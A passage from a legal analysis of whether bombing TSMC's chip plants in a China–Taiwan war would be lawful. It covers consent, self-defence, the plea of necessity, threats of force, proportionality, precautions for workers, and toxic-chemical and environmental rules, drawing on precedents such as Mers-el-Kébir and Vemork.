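The United States might not need Taiwan's request if China also attacked American forces, for example by firing on their bases in Japan or Guam. It could then fight China in self-defence, which might include bombing a plant that Chinese troops held and used. Self-defence would not justify bombing a plant still in Taiwanese hands, because Taiwan would not have attacked anyone.

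In either case, Article 51 of the Charter requires the United States to report any act of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the court treated a missing report as possible evidence that a government did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. A secret strike that Washington refused to acknowledge would go unreported, which would weaken a claim of self-defence.

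### If Taiwan's government falls or goes into exile

In many of the scenarios that worry Americans, Taiwan is losing, and it may be unclear who can consent to a strike on its behalf. A mayor or local commander normally could not. When Belgium sent troops into newly independent Congo in 1960, one dispute was whether a provincial leader's consent could replace the central government's.

A government that escapes abroad can keep its authority. Iraq overran Kuwait within days in August 1990, but the emir's government asked for help from exile in Saudi Arabia, and other states accepted its right to do so. If Beijing installed a new administration in Taipei that cancelled all earlier agreements with the United States, Taiwan's exiled government could argue that the cancellation was void because Chinese troops had coerced the new administration.

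A Taiwanese government in exile would be in a weaker position than Kuwait's was. Nearly every government recognised Kuwait as a state, and a state continues to exist while an enemy occupies it. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan, and part of the case for treating it like a state is that its government actually runs the island. That part of the case would weaken the longer the government was in exile. An agreement signed before the fall of Taipei would help, because the United States could say that nobody with the authority to withdraw it had freely done so. But an American planner should be wary of relying on the agreement for years, because the government that signed it would no longer control any territory.

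If Taiwan's leaders surrendered and asked all sides to stop fighting, their request for help would end. The United States could argue that the surrender was invalid because China had obtained it by illegal force, but it would still need some Taiwanese authority that wanted the plants bombed.

### Romania, Mers-el-Kébir and Vemork

Allies have destroyed each other's property to keep it from an enemy. The three cases below show what difference consent makes, but they predate the UN Charter, so they can't establish what Article 2(4) allows.

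In late 1916, as Romania retreated from German and Austro-Hungarian forces, its ally Britain sent the engineer and member of Parliament John Norton-Griffiths to wreck the oil industry around Ploiești. The Romanian government reluctantly agreed. Demolition parties blocked wells, burned storage tanks and smashed refinery machinery. Norton-Griffiths had little patience with officials or owners who hesitated, and some accounts suggest that he went ahead without waiting for them. This is the closest precedent for an American strike with Taiwan's consent. It shows that an invaded country may let an ally do the demolition, and that the ally may be in more of a hurry than its host. Unlike forces striking from a distance, Norton-Griffiths's men were on the ground and could see who was in the building.

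O'Brien compared destroying TSMC with Britain's attack on the fleet of its ally France at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria. France did not consent to the attack. It had signed an armistice with Germany in June 1940, but it still had a government, which wanted to keep its ships. On 3 July, within two weeks of the armistice, the British offered the French admiral several choices. He could join them, sail to a British port or the West Indies with reduced crews, or sink the ships himself. He refused, and they opened fire. France broke off diplomatic relations and sent aircraft to bomb Gibraltar, although neither country declared war.

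French naval leaders had promised that Germany would never get the fleet. In November 1942, when German troops entered Toulon, French crews sank the ships there. Britain could not have known in 1940 that the French would keep their promise, and it had reasons to doubt them. Still, the episode weakens the argument that a foreign power must destroy an ally's assets because the ally can't be trusted to do it.

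The third case, the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, is the most useful for understanding the position of a government in exile. Germany had occupied Norway, but the Norwegian government was in London and the Allies still recognised it. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's heavy-water cells without killing anyone. In November American bombers attacked the plant and killed about 20 Norwegian civilians. The exiled government protested that nobody had consulted it. A few months later, when Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water out by ferry, Norwegian saboteurs radioed London for permission to sink the boat. London agreed, and the sinking killed 14 Norwegians.

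The United States could justify bombing a German-run plant because it was at war with Germany, and it might justify bombing a Chinese-run fab in the same way if it were at war with China. The Norwegian protest suggests that an ally with this justification should still consult the exiled government, which was willing to approve an operation that would kill its own citizens but expected to be asked.

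### What Taiwan's legal status changes

China's position is that Taiwan is a Chinese province and that its future is an internal matter. In a 2025 talk, *What Does International Law Say About Defending Taiwan?*, Ku explains that Article 2(4) does not protect Taiwan from China if Taiwan is not a state. If Taiwan is part of China, an American military operation there violates China's territorial integrity. Ku cites a study that found that about 142 countries, roughly 74 percent of the UN's members, explicitly endorse Beijing's One China principle.

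Beijing has serious arguments that Taiwan is part of China. The Allies declared during the Second World War that Japan must return Taiwan to China. The UN gave China's seat to the Beijing government in 1971, and Taiwan has never formally declared independence from China. Saul, in *Would war over Taiwan be legal?*, thinks the conventional legal answer favours Beijing. States may use force to suppress separatism, as the United States did in its own civil war, and only a state may ask others for help in self-defence. RealClearWorld's *Why Defending Taiwan Is Illegal* (2014) applies the same reasoning to Japan, which on this view could not legally fight in Taiwan without China's consent, even if Taipei invited it.

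One counterargument is the American view, which Dutton sets out in *What Does International Law Say About Taiwan?*, that title to Taiwan did not return to China after the war and remains undetermined. Japan gave up the island in the 1951 peace treaty without naming a recipient. Endorsing the One China principle is also not quite the same as agreeing that China may invade, and Ku notes that the 142 countries do not say so explicitly.

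There are three main alternatives to Beijing's view:

1. **Taiwan is a state.** It has a population, a territory, a government and some capacity for foreign relations, which is the traditional test. On a rival theory a state also needs recognition, and Taiwan had only 12 diplomatic allies by early 2024. Article 51 mentions armed attacks on UN members, but the United States argued during the Vietnam War that South Vietnam, which was not a member, had the same inherent right to defend itself and receive help.
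2. **Taiwan is a de facto regime.** This means a government that has run a territory for a long time without general recognition as a state. Ku cites scholars who think the ban on force protects such regimes. Many governments accused the United States of violating Article 2(4) when it bombed North Vietnam, which Washington did not recognise. A 1974 UN definition of aggression also uses "state" without regard to recognition or UN membership.
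3. **Taiwan's people have a right to self-determination.** China would then be suppressing that right by force. Ku finds this the most morally appealing argument, but both he and Saul think it is legally difficult. Many governments fear separatists of their own, and even a people with this right may be entitled only to autonomy.

| View of Taiwan | Who may consent to an American strike | Can the US defend Taiwan at its request? | War between China and Taiwan |
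|---|---|---|---|
| Part of China | Beijing | No | Internal |
| Separate state | Taipei | Yes | International |
| De facto regime | Taipei, at least while it governs | Arguably | Disputed |
| People with a right to self-determination | Probably Taipei, as their elected government | Weakly supported | Disputed |

Ku would advise the American government that defending Taiwan is legal, and he recommends the de facto argument for persuading cautious allies such as Japan. He also expects the United States to lose a vote in the UN General Assembly. Saul thinks Beijing might be more likely to prevail. The de facto argument seems the most practical for Washington because it doesn't require the United States to recognise a new state during a crisis, but it has far less support among governments than Beijing's view.

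An uninvited American strike on a plant that Taiwan still held would be unlawful under all of these views. It would be a use of force against Taiwan if Taiwan is a state or a protected regime, and against China if Taiwan is part of China. If Taiwan's people have a right to choose their future, the United States would be overriding their choice. An American lawyer could defend the strike only by claiming that Taiwan belongs to nobody and has no legal protection, but then the United States would have no legal reason to object to a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

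Saul criticises governments that "deny Taiwan is a state, but defend it as if it were". If the United States bombed TSMC's plants against Taiwan's wishes, it would be even less consistent, because it would be invoking Taiwan's rights against China while ignoring them itself.

With Taipei's consent, an ally's strike on the plants would be lawful under the rules on the use of force if Taiwan is a state, and arguably if it is a de facto regime. It would be illegal if, as Beijing holds, Taiwan is part of China. The same applies to a strike on a captured plant at Taiwan's request, if the strike is necessary to defend Taiwan. China would call that strike an attack on its own territory and might claim a right to respond in self-defence.

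### Who would be at war with whom

A single campaign could legally involve more than one war. According to Articles of War's *Prisoners of War and a Taiwan Conflict*, the prevailing legal position is that fighting between China and Taiwan would at first be an internal conflict. If the United States joined, an international conflict between it and China would exist alongside the internal one. The whole war could become international if Taiwan formally declared independence and met the criteria for statehood, or if the United States gained "overall control" of Taiwan's forces, for instance by coordinating or directing their operations.

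If an American missile and a Taiwanese missile hit the same captured fab an hour apart, the two strikes might formally belong to different kinds of war. The difference would matter mainly to the people who fired the missiles. China would have to treat a captured American crew as prisoners of war, but it could try a captured Taiwanese crew for rebellion.

An uninvited American strike might also start an armed conflict between the United States and Taiwan. Lawless quotes the Red Cross commentary of 1952, under which any difference between two states "leading to the intervention of armed forces" is enough. The US State Department has used a similar definition that covers hostile action between two parties' armed forces, whatever its duration or intensity. Read strictly, that definition might not cover a missile that hit only a factory until Taiwan's forces fired back. Under the Red Cross's clearer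 2016 commentary, one side can start an international armed conflict by itself, even if the other doesn't respond and the target is civilian.

If Taiwan counts as a state, an uninvited US strike on a TSMC plant would therefore probably create an international armed conflict between the two, however brief. It certainly would if Taiwan's air defences shot at the bombers, as Chiu suggested, which they would have a right to do. This might happen while both countries were fighting China.

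If Taiwan is not a state, the law of armed conflict might not apply between the United States and Taiwan. It normally applies between a state and an organised group outside it only when fighting is sustained, and a single missile strike would not meet that threshold. The law would still cover the strike if it was part of a war the United States was already fighting with China.

The two governments might prefer not to call the strike a war. Lawless cites the June 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops on their disputed border, after which neither country acknowledged an armed conflict. Taiwan would have strong reasons to do the same if it still needed American help against China. But whether a conflict exists depends mainly on what happened, and Taiwan's silence would not make the strike legal.

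### The plea of necessity

If the United States had neither permission nor a valid claim of self-defence, its lawyers might plead necessity, a general excuse in the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. It differs from military necessity, which is part of the law of war. ICRC's *Necessity defence* describes necessity as a situation in which breaking the law is a state's only means of saving an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Article 25 of a set of rules that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001 lists the conditions.

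The United States could probably show an **essential interest** in preventing a rival from gaining a large military advantage, which would qualify if any security interest does. It could not rely on an interest in securing the supply of chips, because the strike would end that supply.

A state must establish objectively that the peril is grave and imminent, not just fear it. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive. A dam that will fail in ten years might meet that test, but China's ability to run a captured fab is hardly that certain. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing* cites an earlier statement by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, that an invasion would make the factories inoperable. If he was right, there would be little peril for a strike to prevent.

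Bombing must also be the **only way** to avert the danger. The plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even an expensive or inconvenient one. The United States could ask Taiwan to disable the machines, or it could help engineers leave, stop American suppliers from servicing the plants, or wait to see whether China restarted production. None of these is certain to work, but together they make it very hard to argue that a strike without Taiwan's consent is the only way.

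The strike must not seriously damage an essential interest of Taiwan or of the international community. This is probably the condition it most clearly fails. Taiwan would lose its most important industry during a war for survival, and Flournoy's estimate of a two-trillion-dollar loss gives some idea of the damage elsewhere.

A state pleading necessity must not have contributed substantially to the situation. The United States could probably meet this condition. Beijing would blame American arms sales and support for Taiwan, but if China chose to invade, the United States could reasonably answer that it had not caused the crisis.

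Even a state that meets all five conditions can't plead necessity if the rule it broke excludes that plea. According to the ICRC, necessity can't excuse a breach of humanitarian law unless that law explicitly allows it, so it could never excuse bombing a civilian factory. Nor can it excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether some smaller uses of force fall outside that ban, but a missile strike on a friendly territory's largest company would be a weak case for such an exception.

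Lawyers often cite Britain's 1967 bombing of the tanker Torrey Canyon as an example of necessity, though Britain did not formally plead it. The ship had run aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed it to burn off the oil after other methods had failed. The ship was Liberian, but nobody protested. The oil was already leaking, the ship was already a wreck, and no country's vital interests depended on it. TSMC's plants would differ in all three respects.

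*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a Texas Law Review article on necessity and cyber operations, quotes the scholar James Crawford, who described the plea of necessity as standing at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law". It also warns that the plea could be abused, because it lets a state violate the rights of countries that did nothing to cause the danger. Taiwan would be one of those countries. Even if a court accepted the plea and excused the bombing, the United States might still have to pay for the damage.

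### When the threat itself is unlawful

The legality of a threat depends on whether the threatened force would be lawful, so the United States may threaten to do whatever it would have a right to do. It could warn China that if China invaded, American forces would help Taiwan at Taiwan's request and would bomb any captured plant that was supplying Chinese troops. On the view that Taiwan may receive help in self-defence, that is an ordinary deterrent threat. Adding "whether or not Taiwan agrees" would make the threat unlawful with respect to plants in Taiwanese hands.

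The American threats are unusual because they are addressed to one government but would harm another. Moulton's hypothetical message was for Beijing, and the bombs would fall on Taiwan. Who receives the message shouldn't matter under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which protects the country that would suffer the force. A robber who tells a bank manager to open the safe or he will shoot a customer has threatened the customer too.

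A threat also has to come from the state. O'Brien and Colby were out of government when they made their remarks. Moulton was in Congress, but a single legislator does not announce American military policy, and he had said the idea was only an example. The same words from the president or the secretary of defense would be much more serious. O'Brien's wording was also vague about who would destroy the plants and whether Taiwan would agree, so a court would have trouble finding an unlawful threat in it.

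Armies plan for many contingencies, and a secret plan is not in itself a threat. The alleged White House plan that Bloomberg reported in 2022 would have become one only if the government had communicated an intention to carry it out. Beijing treated the reported plan as more than a contingency plan. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, asked why the United States kept professing support for peace while "covertly formulating" a plan to destroy Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

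China has a similar problem. Article 8 of its 2005 Anti-Secession Law commits it to using "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. Beijing regards this as a domestic law about a domestic matter. If Taiwan is a state or a protected regime, the article is a standing threat of force, and a much more official one than Moulton's conference remarks.

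## Weighing civilian deaths and wider civilian harm

A chip plant can be a military objective and still be unlawful to bomb, because hundreds of engineers and technicians may be inside. The attacker must weigh the civilian harm it expects against the military gain it expects, and take precautions to reduce that harm. These duties cover an American strike on a captured plant and a Chinese strike on a plant Taiwan holds. They probably don't apply in the same form if Taiwan demolishes its own plants, because that isn't an attack in the legal sense.

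### The proportionality rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack that may be expected to incidentally kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects, if that harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule is also customary law, so it binds the United States and Taiwan.

The legal test weighs the civilian harm and military advantage expected before the attack. If a missile malfunctions and kills 50 people in a nearby street, the attack may still have been lawful when the commander ordered it. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties.

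The expected civilian harm includes deaths and injuries among workers and neighbours, and damage to nearby houses and to any TSMC building not used for military work. It excludes harm to Chinese soldiers guarding the site. Most lawyers would also exclude damage to the production hall, because they treat the whole hall as a military objective once the enemy uses part of it for military work.

The advantage is what the attacker gains from that particular attack. If it included the value of winning the war, a government that believed its survival was at stake could justify almost any number of deaths. Modirzadeh writes that the war American military lawyers are preparing for would have "extraordinarily high consequences for civilian death and destruction". Such a war might offer more targets whose destruction would bring a large military gain. The rule would allow more civilian deaths in attacks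 on those targets, but not in attacks that would bring only a small gain.

According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, a "concrete and direct" advantage should be substantial and relatively close, and attackers should disregard advantages that would appear only in the long term. This seriously weakens the case for bombing a captured fab because of what it might make in several years, since the attack would almost certainly kill the workers for a distant and speculative gain.

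### Workers in the plant

A TSMC engineer is a civilian, even if the chips she makes go into missiles. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and factory work doesn't qualify. Munitions workers are the textbook example of civilians who keep that protection, according to Just Security's *Defense Dept Law of War Manual and Its Unintended Readings on Civilians*, which cites the British military manual and an Israeli high court decision, among others. An attacker may target the factory but must count everyone in it when weighing the expected civilian harm.

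The US Defense Department took a different view when it first published its Law of War Manual in June 2015. Harm to munitions workers, the manual said, "would be understood not to prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule", because the workers had "assumed the risk". Read literally, this would let a planner disregard harm to 400 workers in a factory when judging whether an attack on it was proportionate.

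The law professors Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman criticised the passage. Lederman pointed out that a road or an apartment building can also be a military objective, so the same reasoning could exclude most of the civilians the rule exists to protect. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in June 2016, including some from national armed forces, also disagreed with the manual.

In November 2016 the department's general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, announced a compromise. Workers would count, but a commander could consider "their choice to support military operations". Critics replied that no state practice supported giving workers less weight on that basis. The scholar Janina Dill argued that a person either counts as one full civilian or is a lawful target herself.

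The revised manual came out that December without O'Connor's sentence. It says that people planning an attack "must consider such workers" and take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them. Lederman welcomed the change in Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016), but he thought the department had only partly fixed the problem. The manual still says that the workers "assume a certain risk of injury", and a footnote quotes a treatise that doubts whether injuries to them weigh as heavily as injuries to other civilians. Officials said in a briefing that the footnotes were research aids and did not state the department's view of the law. The manual doesn't explain this, so a military lawyer could easily take the footnote as official guidance. The 2023 revision, as Just Security describes it, seems to have left the passage on workers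 unchanged.

Another passage lets commanders consider the defending force's responsibility for employing civilians at a military objective. An American planner could use it to argue that China had put the workers in danger by running the plant. The scholar Adil Haque thinks the passage makes sense only as guidance for judging a strike afterwards, since otherwise it would bring the discount back. Although a leading handbook's 2021 edition still describes the weight of such workers' lives as "a question not yet answered", most of the authorities count every civilian equally.

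A discount would be especially hard to defend at a captured TSMC plant. Its engineers took jobs with a company that made phone and computer chips, and might be working only because Chinese soldiers had ordered them to. It would be perverse to say they had chosen to support China's military operations.

### Timing, warnings and weapons

Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Lederman stresses that this duty is separate from the proportionality rule, and the American manual states that it applies even when the expected harm isn't excessive. A strike that killed 50 workers for a large military gain could therefore be proportionate but still unlawful if the attacker could easily have killed only five.

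The attacker should first verify the target by finding out what the plant makes and for whom. It should also estimate how many people are inside at different hours. Just Security suggests that Ukraine may rightly have chosen to strike the Wildberries warehouses in the early morning because fewer civilians would be there. Timing would help less at a fab, which runs day and night. A night strike might spare the office staff, but a production crew would still be in the cleanroom. The worst time would be a shift change, when two crews are on site, as they reportedly were in Bryansk.

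Precautions to protect civilians can make an attack harder. American commanders timed the bombing of Vemork for the workers' lunch break. The aircraft reached the Norwegian coast early and circled to keep to the schedule, which alerted the German defences. The raid still killed civilians, many of them in an air-raid shelter.

An attacker must also give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Surprise matters less against a fab, which can't be moved. But China could use the time to drive away the finished chips or lock the workers in. Using civilians as a shield is illegal, but under Article 51(8) one side's violation does not release the other from its duties. The attacker would still have to include those workers in its estimate of civilian casualties, along with any who hear a warning and decide to stay. It would therefore need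 to see who left before relying on a lower estimate.

NATO's bombing of the Serbian state television building in Belgrade in April 1999 shows how contested such cases can be. The missiles struck at night and killed 16 employees, and the station was back on the air within hours. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the casualties were high but not clearly disproportionate, assuming the building was a military objective. Amnesty International called the attack a war crime. Evidence conflicted on whether NATO had warned anyone. A Serbian court later imprisoned the station's director for failing to evacuate the staff.

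China would have duties of its own at a captured plant. Article 58 requires the side that controls civilians to try, as far as feasible, to move them away from military objectives. The rule doesn't require every workplace near a target to close. Lederman's example is the Pentagon, which the United States would not have to empty of civilians in a war. Still, if China kept a full shift at work after a credible warning, it would share the blame for the deaths.

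The choice of weapon matters too. Even a hard shock can put a cleanroom out of use, so an attacker might stop production with a smaller warhead, or by hitting the equipment that supplies the hall with power and filtered air. It would need a good reason to use a bomb that brought the roof down on the workers. (A weapon that burst the chemical tanks would endanger the neighbours as well.)

### Disabling the machines instead

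Under Article 57(3), an attacker that could gain a similar military advantage from any of several targets must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The American manual contains much the same rule, "provided that all other factors are equal". The legal scholar Sean Watts worries that the rule is too restrictive, while Lederman thinks it follows from the old principle that military necessity justifies only indispensable measures.

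An attacker that wanted to keep guidance chips out of Chinese missiles might be able to choose between the fab, the plant that packages its chips, a railway depot and the factory that assembles the missiles. The missile factory might employ fewer people, and destroying it might help sooner. But it would probably be on the Chinese mainland, where an American strike could widen the war, so a commander could reasonably say that the other factors were not equal.

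A remote shut-off is a different method rather than a different target, so it comes under the broader duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm. If ASML could switch off a captured plant's lithography machines and China could not restart them, bombing the building with workers inside would add almost no military advantage and would very probably be unlawful.

The attacker would be much less certain in practice, because China might have cut the cables or repaired the machines. Some older production lines don't depend on the machines that ASML can reportedly switch off. ASML is a private Dutch company, and if it refused to act, the shut-off would not be a feasible option for the United States. Even if ASML sent the command, American intelligence might struggle to confirm from outside that it had worked.

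Removing key parts by hand would be more reliable, but once a plant had been captured, it would require a raid. The law is unclear on how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. A commander could reasonably decline to send a small team into an occupied city to remove the optics from a lithography machine.

The attacks on Vemork support both sides of this argument. Norwegian commandos stopped production there without killing anyone, so a less harmful method was available. But Germany repaired the plant within months, so the Allies bombed it. A method that stops production for three months doesn't offer the same advantage as one that stops it for three years.

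The duty to take precautions therefore wouldn't always rule out bombing, but it would usually rule it out as a first step against an idle plant. Such a plant would need months before it could supply Chinese forces, so the attacker would have time to try disabling the machines and see whether that worked. If the plant were already supplying missiles that struck Taiwan every night, a commander would have much less reason to wait for an uncertain method to work.

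### Reverberating effects

Destroying a power station can kill hospital patients several kilometres away. Lawyers call this a reverberating effect. According to Just Security, an attacker must take such effects into account if they are reasonably foreseeable and consist of death, injury, illness or damage to civilian objects, though the outer limits of this duty remain unclear.

Some effects of bombing a fab would be local and fairly easy to predict. If the attacker hit a substation that also served a hospital or a water-treatment works, the resulting illness and deaths would belong in the assessment. So would the harm from a fire that spread to nearby homes.

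The global effects are much harder to weigh. Chips from Taiwan go into ventilators, scanners, ambulances and the networks that carry emergency calls. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ResMed, a maker of breathing machines, could not get enough chips to meet demand. If a hospital could not replace a machine, people could die in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

It would be hard to justify ignoring those people only because they live far away. The Protocol defines the civilian population as all persons who are civilians, and the proportionality rule doesn't mention distance or nationality. A better objection is that their deaths are hard to foresee and to attribute to the strike. Between the strike and a death in a German hospital, there might be a chip designer, a device maker, a stockpile, a replacement supplier and a government that decided who got the remaining chips,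 so a commander can't reliably estimate how many patients would die.

Better information could change the answer. If the commander knew that one production hall was the only source of a chip for a certain ventilator, and that hospitals had two months' supply, the deaths would be reasonably foreseeable, and the commander should count them even if the number was rough. Knowing only that modern medicine needs chips probably isn't enough, though it would be a good reason to ask someone who knew the supply chain.

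The harm also counts only if the strike causes it. If China had captured the plant and exports had already stopped, patients abroad would be short of equipment whether or not the United States bombed the plant, though bombing it might prolong the shortage. Bombing a working plant that could still export chips would cause far more of this harm, so reverberating effects could weigh most heavily against a Chinese strike early in a war.

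### Jobs, supply chains and the world economy

The proportionality rule covers civilian deaths, injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. If the destruction of TSMC's plants put 100,000 people out of work, the rule would not count the unemployment itself or the lost profits of Apple and Nvidia. It also would not count a stoppage at a German car factory that ran out of chips, because the factory would be undamaged and could start again when chips arrived.

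Some harm falls between lost income and physical injury. Poverty makes people ill, and a deep world recession would almost certainly kill some of them. A lawyer could argue for counting those deaths because they are foreseeable in a general sense. But an attacker would then have to estimate the health effects of every rise in unemployment, and there is little sign that armies accept such a duty. The best test is probably whether the attacker can identify a specific physical harm and a reasonably clear way the attack would cause it. Under that test, a shortage of a particular ventilator could count, but a fall in world income would not.

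The estimated economic losses are still enormous. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or about 9.6 percent of global output. It expects output to fall by 6.6 percent in the United States, 11 percent in China and 23 percent in South Korea, and assumes a 40 percent fall in Taiwan. In September 2026 Raymond Greene, the head of America's unofficial embassy in Taipei, said that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026).

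Bloomberg Economics' $10.6 trillion estimate covers more than the bombing of the plants, and it gives no separate figure for that. The estimate already assumes that the world loses access to Taiwan's chips because of the fighting, a blockade or cuts to power and supplies. It also includes the collapse of trade between the two powers, disrupted shipping and a financial shock. If the plants had already stopped for the year, destroying them would add little to the first year's losses.

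Most of the extra cost would come later. In a separate blockade scenario, Bloomberg Economics estimates that world output would fall by 5.3 percent in the first year, largely because of missing chips. It notes that recovery could begin when the blockade ended if the fabs were intact. Restarting intact fabs might take months, while replacing a destroyed one would take years. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

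The blockade figure gives a rough idea of what each additional year without Taiwanese chips might cost. It is 5.3 percent of world output, or about $5.9 trillion using the output implied by Bloomberg's numbers. This is probably too high for a strike, because it includes tariffs and financial losses, and because other countries would expand production over time. It would also be too high if the strike destroyed only a few buildings, or if China would have kept a captured plant's chips from the rest of the world anyway. The added cost could range from almost nothing to several trillion dollars, depending mainly on whether the plants would otherwise have resumed supplying the world after the war.

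A government deciding whether to bomb the plants would be reckless to ignore harm on that scale. But the proportionality rule covers only the foreseeable physical harm to civilians or their property.

### A worked example

In an invented example, China has captured a plant with one production hall, where 400 civilians work on an ordinary shift and 40 remain after a warning. The attacker expects a strike to kill half of the people inside and nobody outside, so it expects 200 deaths without a warning and 20 with one.

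In the strong case, the hall is the only source of a guidance chip for missiles that hit Taiwan's airfields and ports every night, and China has two weeks' supply of the chip. In the weak case, the hall is idle, and Chinese engineers might use it to make military processors in four years.

| | 400 people inside, 200 expected deaths | 40 people inside, 20 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong advantage: chips going into missiles now** | Open to serious dispute, and probably unlawful if a warning was feasible | Probably lawful |
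| **Weak advantage: possible output in four years** | Unlawful | Very probably unlawful |

Reasonable commanders could disagree about the strong case with 400 people inside. One might decide that ending the missile attacks within weeks was worth 200 deaths. Another might find that many deaths excessive because China could switch to a different missile. Even the first commander would have to explain why they gave no warning, since a warning would have spared about 180 people and the hall could not be moved. They might answer that the missiles were about to hit a fleet carrying reinforcements, and that even a day's delay would let China move the last batch of chips out of the building.

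In the strong case, most military lawyers would probably accept the strike if 40 people were inside. The attacker would still have to use a suitable weapon and call off the strike if the workers came back.

In the weak case, 200 deaths would plainly be excessive. Twenty deaths would very probably be excessive too, because the gain is so distant and uncertain that the attacker may not be able to count it at all. The attacker would also have four years to find another method. Even if all 40 people left and nobody died, the strike would be unlawful, because an idle plant whose military use is only a future possibility isn't a military objective.

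Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so one can't test whether an attack is proportionate by, for example, estimating that the missiles would kill 300 Taiwanese soldiers and subtracting the 200 workers. The rule doesn't set how many soldiers' lives equal a worker's, or how to weigh a worker's life against an airfield that stays open. For the same reason, "excessive" doesn't mean "greater than". The committee that examined the Belgrade bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give civilian deaths and military advantage the same relative values.

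Armies do set numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths, but mostly to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's permission for strikes they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. That threshold did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

The warning could also reduce the military gain in the example. If China used the time to truck out a year's supply of guidance chips, destroying the hall would no longer stop the missiles within weeks. The attacker would then have to judge the strike again, with only 20 expected deaths but a much smaller gain.

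## Toxic chemicals and damage to the environment

A strike on a chip plant could kill people who live nearby even if every missile hits its target, because fabs store gases and acids that are dangerous to breathe. Those deaths count under the proportionality rule like any others. The law of armed conflict also has special rules on the natural environment and on certain dangerous installations, but these rules are narrow, and a strike on a fab would probably not break them.

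### What a fab stores

Four substances cause much of the concern. The table gives the airborne concentration of each, in parts per million (ppm), that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health considers immediately dangerous to life or health. The storage column describes common practice, but an attacker would need the inventory of the particular plant.

| Substance | Use in a fab | Effect if it escapes | Dangerous level | Common storage |
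|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silane | Depositing layers of silicon | Catches fire in air, sometimes after a delay in which a cloud builds up and explodes | Fire is the main danger | Cylinders, or bulk containers that can hold tonnes |
| Arsine | Adding arsenic to silicon | Destroys red blood cells, often with a delay of hours | 3 ppm | Small cylinders |
| Phosphine | Adding phosphorus to silicon | Damages the lungs and heart, and burns easily | 50 ppm | Small cylinders |
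| Hydrofluoric acid | Etching and cleaning wafers | Burns the skin and lungs, and can stop the heart by binding calcium in the blood | 30 ppm, as vapour | Drums and tanks, often tonnes in all |

Arsine is the most poisonous of the four, but hydrofluoric acid probably endangers more people nearby. One kilogram of arsine, mixed evenly, would bring about 100,000 cubic metres of air to the dangerous level, the volume of a hall 100 metres square and 10 metres high. A leak indoors could kill everyone there, but outside the wind would soon dilute the gas. One tonne of hydrogen fluoride, the vapour that the acid gives off, would do the same to about 41 million cubic metres, enough to cover a square kilometre to a height of 40 metres. Real clouds don't mix evenly, and fabs mostly keep the acid dissolved in water, which slows evaporation, though a fire would speed it up.

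An accident in Gumi, South Korea, in September 2012 gives some idea of the possible harm. About eight tonnes of hydrogen fluoride escaped from a chemical plant while workers were unloading a tank. Five people died, thousands of residents sought medical treatment, and crops withered on about 200 hectares. The same weight of a fab's acid would probably do less harm because it is diluted. A fire that gutted a new fab in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park in October 1997 caused no mass poisoning. But safety valves have time to close when a fire starts in a cleanroom, and they might not if a missile hit the gas store.

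Taiwan built its chip industry in and around cities. The Hsinchu park borders two universities, and some homes are within a few hundred metres of it. TSMC's newest Hsinchu plant is in Baoshan, a township with two reservoirs that supply the area. TSMC also has a 2-nanometre plant in Kaohsiung, a city of about 2.7 million people. A toxic cloud could therefore reach many civilians, though the number would depend on the wind, the time of day and which tank burst.

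### Widespread, long-term and severe

Under Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I, armed forces may not fight in a way that is meant to do "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment, or that they can expect to do so. Article 55 repeats the ban, with a reference to the population's health or survival, and requires care to protect the environment against such damage. Unlike the proportionality rule, the ban applies no matter how much military advantage a commander expects from an attack.

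The damage must meet all three conditions, and the Protocol defines none of them. The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (2020) propose these meanings:

- **Widespread** damage extends to several hundred square kilometres. The figure comes from a 1976 treaty against using environmental modification, such as artificial earthquakes, as a weapon.
- **Long-term** damage lasts for years, possibly 10 to 30. Some of the governments that drafted the Protocol thought 20 or 30 years should be the minimum.
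- **Severe** damage disrupts an ecosystem, or harms the health or survival of the population, on a large scale.

The drafters had in mind the Vietnam War, in which American forces sprayed defoliants over millions of hectares. The damage to crops at Gumi covered about two square kilometres. The ICRC would add up separate patches of damage, so the damage from a campaign against many fabs might be counted together. Yet even if destroying 20 plants ruined two square kilometres around each one, the total would be only 40 square kilometres. The most plausible way for the damage to become widespread is through a river or an aquifer, which could carry the pollution further.

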